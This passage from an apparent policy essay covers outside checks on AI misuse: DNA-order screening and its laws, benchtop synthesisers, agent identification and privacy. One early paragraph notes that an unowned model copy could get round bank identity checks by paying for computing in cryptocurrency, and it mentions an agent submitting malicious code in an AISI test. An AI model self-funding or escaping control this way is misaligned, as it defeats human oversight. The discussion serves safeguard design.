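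The person who receives an agent's work can also reject it. In a test by AISI in the summer of 2026, the maintainer of an open-source project rejected malicious code from an agent. This kind of review only works if maintainers have time to read submissions, and agents can produce code much faster than volunteers can read it.

Banks' identity checks are a serious obstacle for a copy with no responsible owner, because it cannot pass them honestly. Cryptocurrency is the main way around them, since anyone can create a wallet without identification. Regulated exchanges check the identity of customers who convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, but a copy that could pay for its computing in cryptocurrency would not need an exchange.

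### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Suppliers of physical materials can restrict access more easily than websites can, because a program can't download a physical product. Screening of synthetic DNA orders is among the most developed controls of this kind. Researchers send a supplier the sequence they want, and the supplier makes the DNA and ships it. They use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and drugs, but somebody could also use it to build a dangerous virus. No known attacker has made a biological weapon this way, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a plan from an American think tank. But AI models may be making the necessary expertise easier to get.

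#### How a supplier checks an order

The supplier first checks the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent standards all call for verifying every customer's identity. Under British guidance, suppliers should also ask customers to update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

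Next, software compares the ordered sequence with databases of DNA from known pathogens and toxins. An order that matches nothing of concern can go into production without further questions.

If there is a match, the supplier's staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use, for instance by reading the customer's publications and checking sanctions lists. Many of these orders are legitimate, since vaccine developers need DNA from dangerous pathogens. The supplier then makes the DNA or refuses the order, and reports suspicious cases to the authorities. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* describes a division of labour in which suppliers detect suspicious orders and governments investigate whether a criminal is behind them.

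Unlike ammunition dealers, DNA suppliers can check the product ordered as well as the buyer. A cartridge for target practice is identical to one for murder, but a DNA supplier can tell from the sequence that a customer wants part of the smallpox virus. Suppliers can question a few customers closely and leave most of the others alone. The same checks apply whether a person, a closed model or a downloaded one designed the sequence.

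Checking sequences is cheap, and some of the software is free, but checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, while AI-assisted review cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. AI could thus remove one of the suppliers' main reasons for not screening, though it also increases the danger.

#### How many suppliers need to screen

About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA. According to IFP, 33% of them are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. Many of the leading companies have voluntarily screened orders for more than a decade through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

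IFP worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande to model how the risk falls as more companies screen DNA orders. In the model, screening achieved very little when fewer than about half of companies did it. The benefit rose quickly once coverage passed 50% to 60%, and IFP proposes a target of over 80% by 2030. Full coverage may be unnecessary because the risk of being refused and reported can also deter people from ordering. The model relies on assumptions about behaviour, and the percentages are shares of companies rather than of the amount of DNA sold.

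By IFP's figures, laws in the United States and the European Union would cover only 36% of companies. Adding China would raise the total to 69%, so meeting the target also depends on companies elsewhere screening voluntarily. American rules can influence some of these companies through trade. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

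Tests suggest that current screening is not good enough. A 2025 study found that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Other experts disputed its methods, but IFP reports that several unpublished tests, carried out with industry and government involvement, supported the general conclusion. Sentinel Bio funds efforts to improve screening, yet three of its staff, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), accept in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, though they expect better tools.

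#### The law in 2026

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued on 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Federally funded life scientists and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| European Union | Screening provisions in the proposed Biotech Act | Nobody until it becomes law |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary |

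Older laws still apply to some orders. Export controls in more than 50 countries restrict shipments of certain dangerous sequences. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* notes that suppliers in the United States must also keep certain toxin sequences from unauthorised buyers, regardless of how they pay.

The new American policy replaces a 2024 framework that was also tied to federal research funding but relied largely on suppliers' assurances. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the changes. Federally funded life scientists must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, use a screening system tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report flagged orders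 and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the researcher's institution.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories or individuals. Two bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could extend screening to them, and NTI wants Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in the next Congress. Several DNA companies support a universal law. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who runs one of them, argues that companies that skip screening can win business away from those that pay for it. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also asked Congress to make screening mandatory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. They have an interest too, because controlling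 DNA puts the burden on another industry.

British ministers are considering a law that would require laboratories to verify that their customers are legitimate and report suspicious requests, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. An analysis cited by IFP estimated that mandatory screening would return £3.50 to British society for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year, which implies costs of about £60 million a year. The estimated benefit must depend heavily on the assumed probability of a deliberate pandemic, which nobody can measure well.

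#### DNA machines already in laboratories

The American policy also has a legacy stock problem. Some laboratories make DNA themselves with a benchtop synthesiser instead of ordering it from a supplier. NTI reports that new machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This requirement resembles the chip licences proposed for AI, except that approval depends on what the machine is about to make.

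Machines already in use can keep running without this check. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Science*, reports that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks but does not require them. In the same account, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warns that the many existing machines could still be misused. Some of these machines need reagent kits from their manufacturer, which may give it another means of control. It could refuse to sell kits to owners who would not install a screening update, and those owners would eventually run out.

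There may also be too little money to enforce the new duties. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the funding. Gronvall calls screening only one measure among many and also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparation.

### Harms that need no outside service

Some harms require only the weights, a computer and offline tools. A person can generate fraudulent messages, cloned voices or abusive images of someone without an agent or an internet connection. Programmers can search downloaded software for flaws on their own machines, so an attacker with enough chips could do much of the work behind something like the $1,000 Firefox attacks without sending anyone a request. An intelligence service can use a model to read messages it has already intercepted.

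Gatekeepers can sometimes intervene after a model has produced its output. A fraudster still needs the victim to send money, so a bank that delays the payment may prevent the loss even though nobody could stop the message. A website can remove an abusive image, but the person who made it may share it privately or use it for blackmail. When an intelligence service uses a model to read its own files, an outsider may have no later chance to intervene.

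### Privacy, anonymity and open access

Identifying agents would also expose their users. If an agent used the same identifier everywhere, companies could combine their records and learn where its owner banks, shops and seeks medical advice. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could use identifiers to find particular agents, then trick them into revealing information or transferring money. An issuer could make records harder to combine by giving the agent a different identifier for each service and keeping the list that connects them. The police could request that list with a warrant, but hackers would want it too, as would governments that persecute their critics.

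A general requirement for signed requests would threaten anonymity even for people who never use an agent. Websites would have to tell these people from unsigned agents, and the obvious way is to ask for proof of identity. A journalist's source or someone looking for help with an abusive partner may have good reasons to refuse. Supporters of identification can reply that most services don't need it. Banks, cloud companies and DNA suppliers have a stronger case for asking who their customers are than a website that only lets people read. Limiting the requirement to a few risky actions would protect most anonymous use but leave agents free to gather information.

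Checks can also limit open access because they tend to favour customers who resemble existing ones. A DNA supplier that looks at publications and university posts can approve a professor more easily than a capable amateur or a scientist at a new company. Making reviews cheaper does not solve this problem, because such customers still lack a publication record. Suppliers can instead accept other evidence, such as a reference from a recognised laboratory, and require only an identity check from customers whose orders contain nothing dangerous.

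Mandatory screening might also help large companies at the expense of small ones. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the challenges for screening policy. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) largely rejects this concern because many companies compete to sell DNA, screening tools are cheap and regulators can adapt the rules to different kinds of business. That reply is reasonable for a market with about 200 suppliers, but it is less convincing for agent identification, where a few technology companies could end up issuing most of the identifiers and deciding whether people who run their own models can get one.
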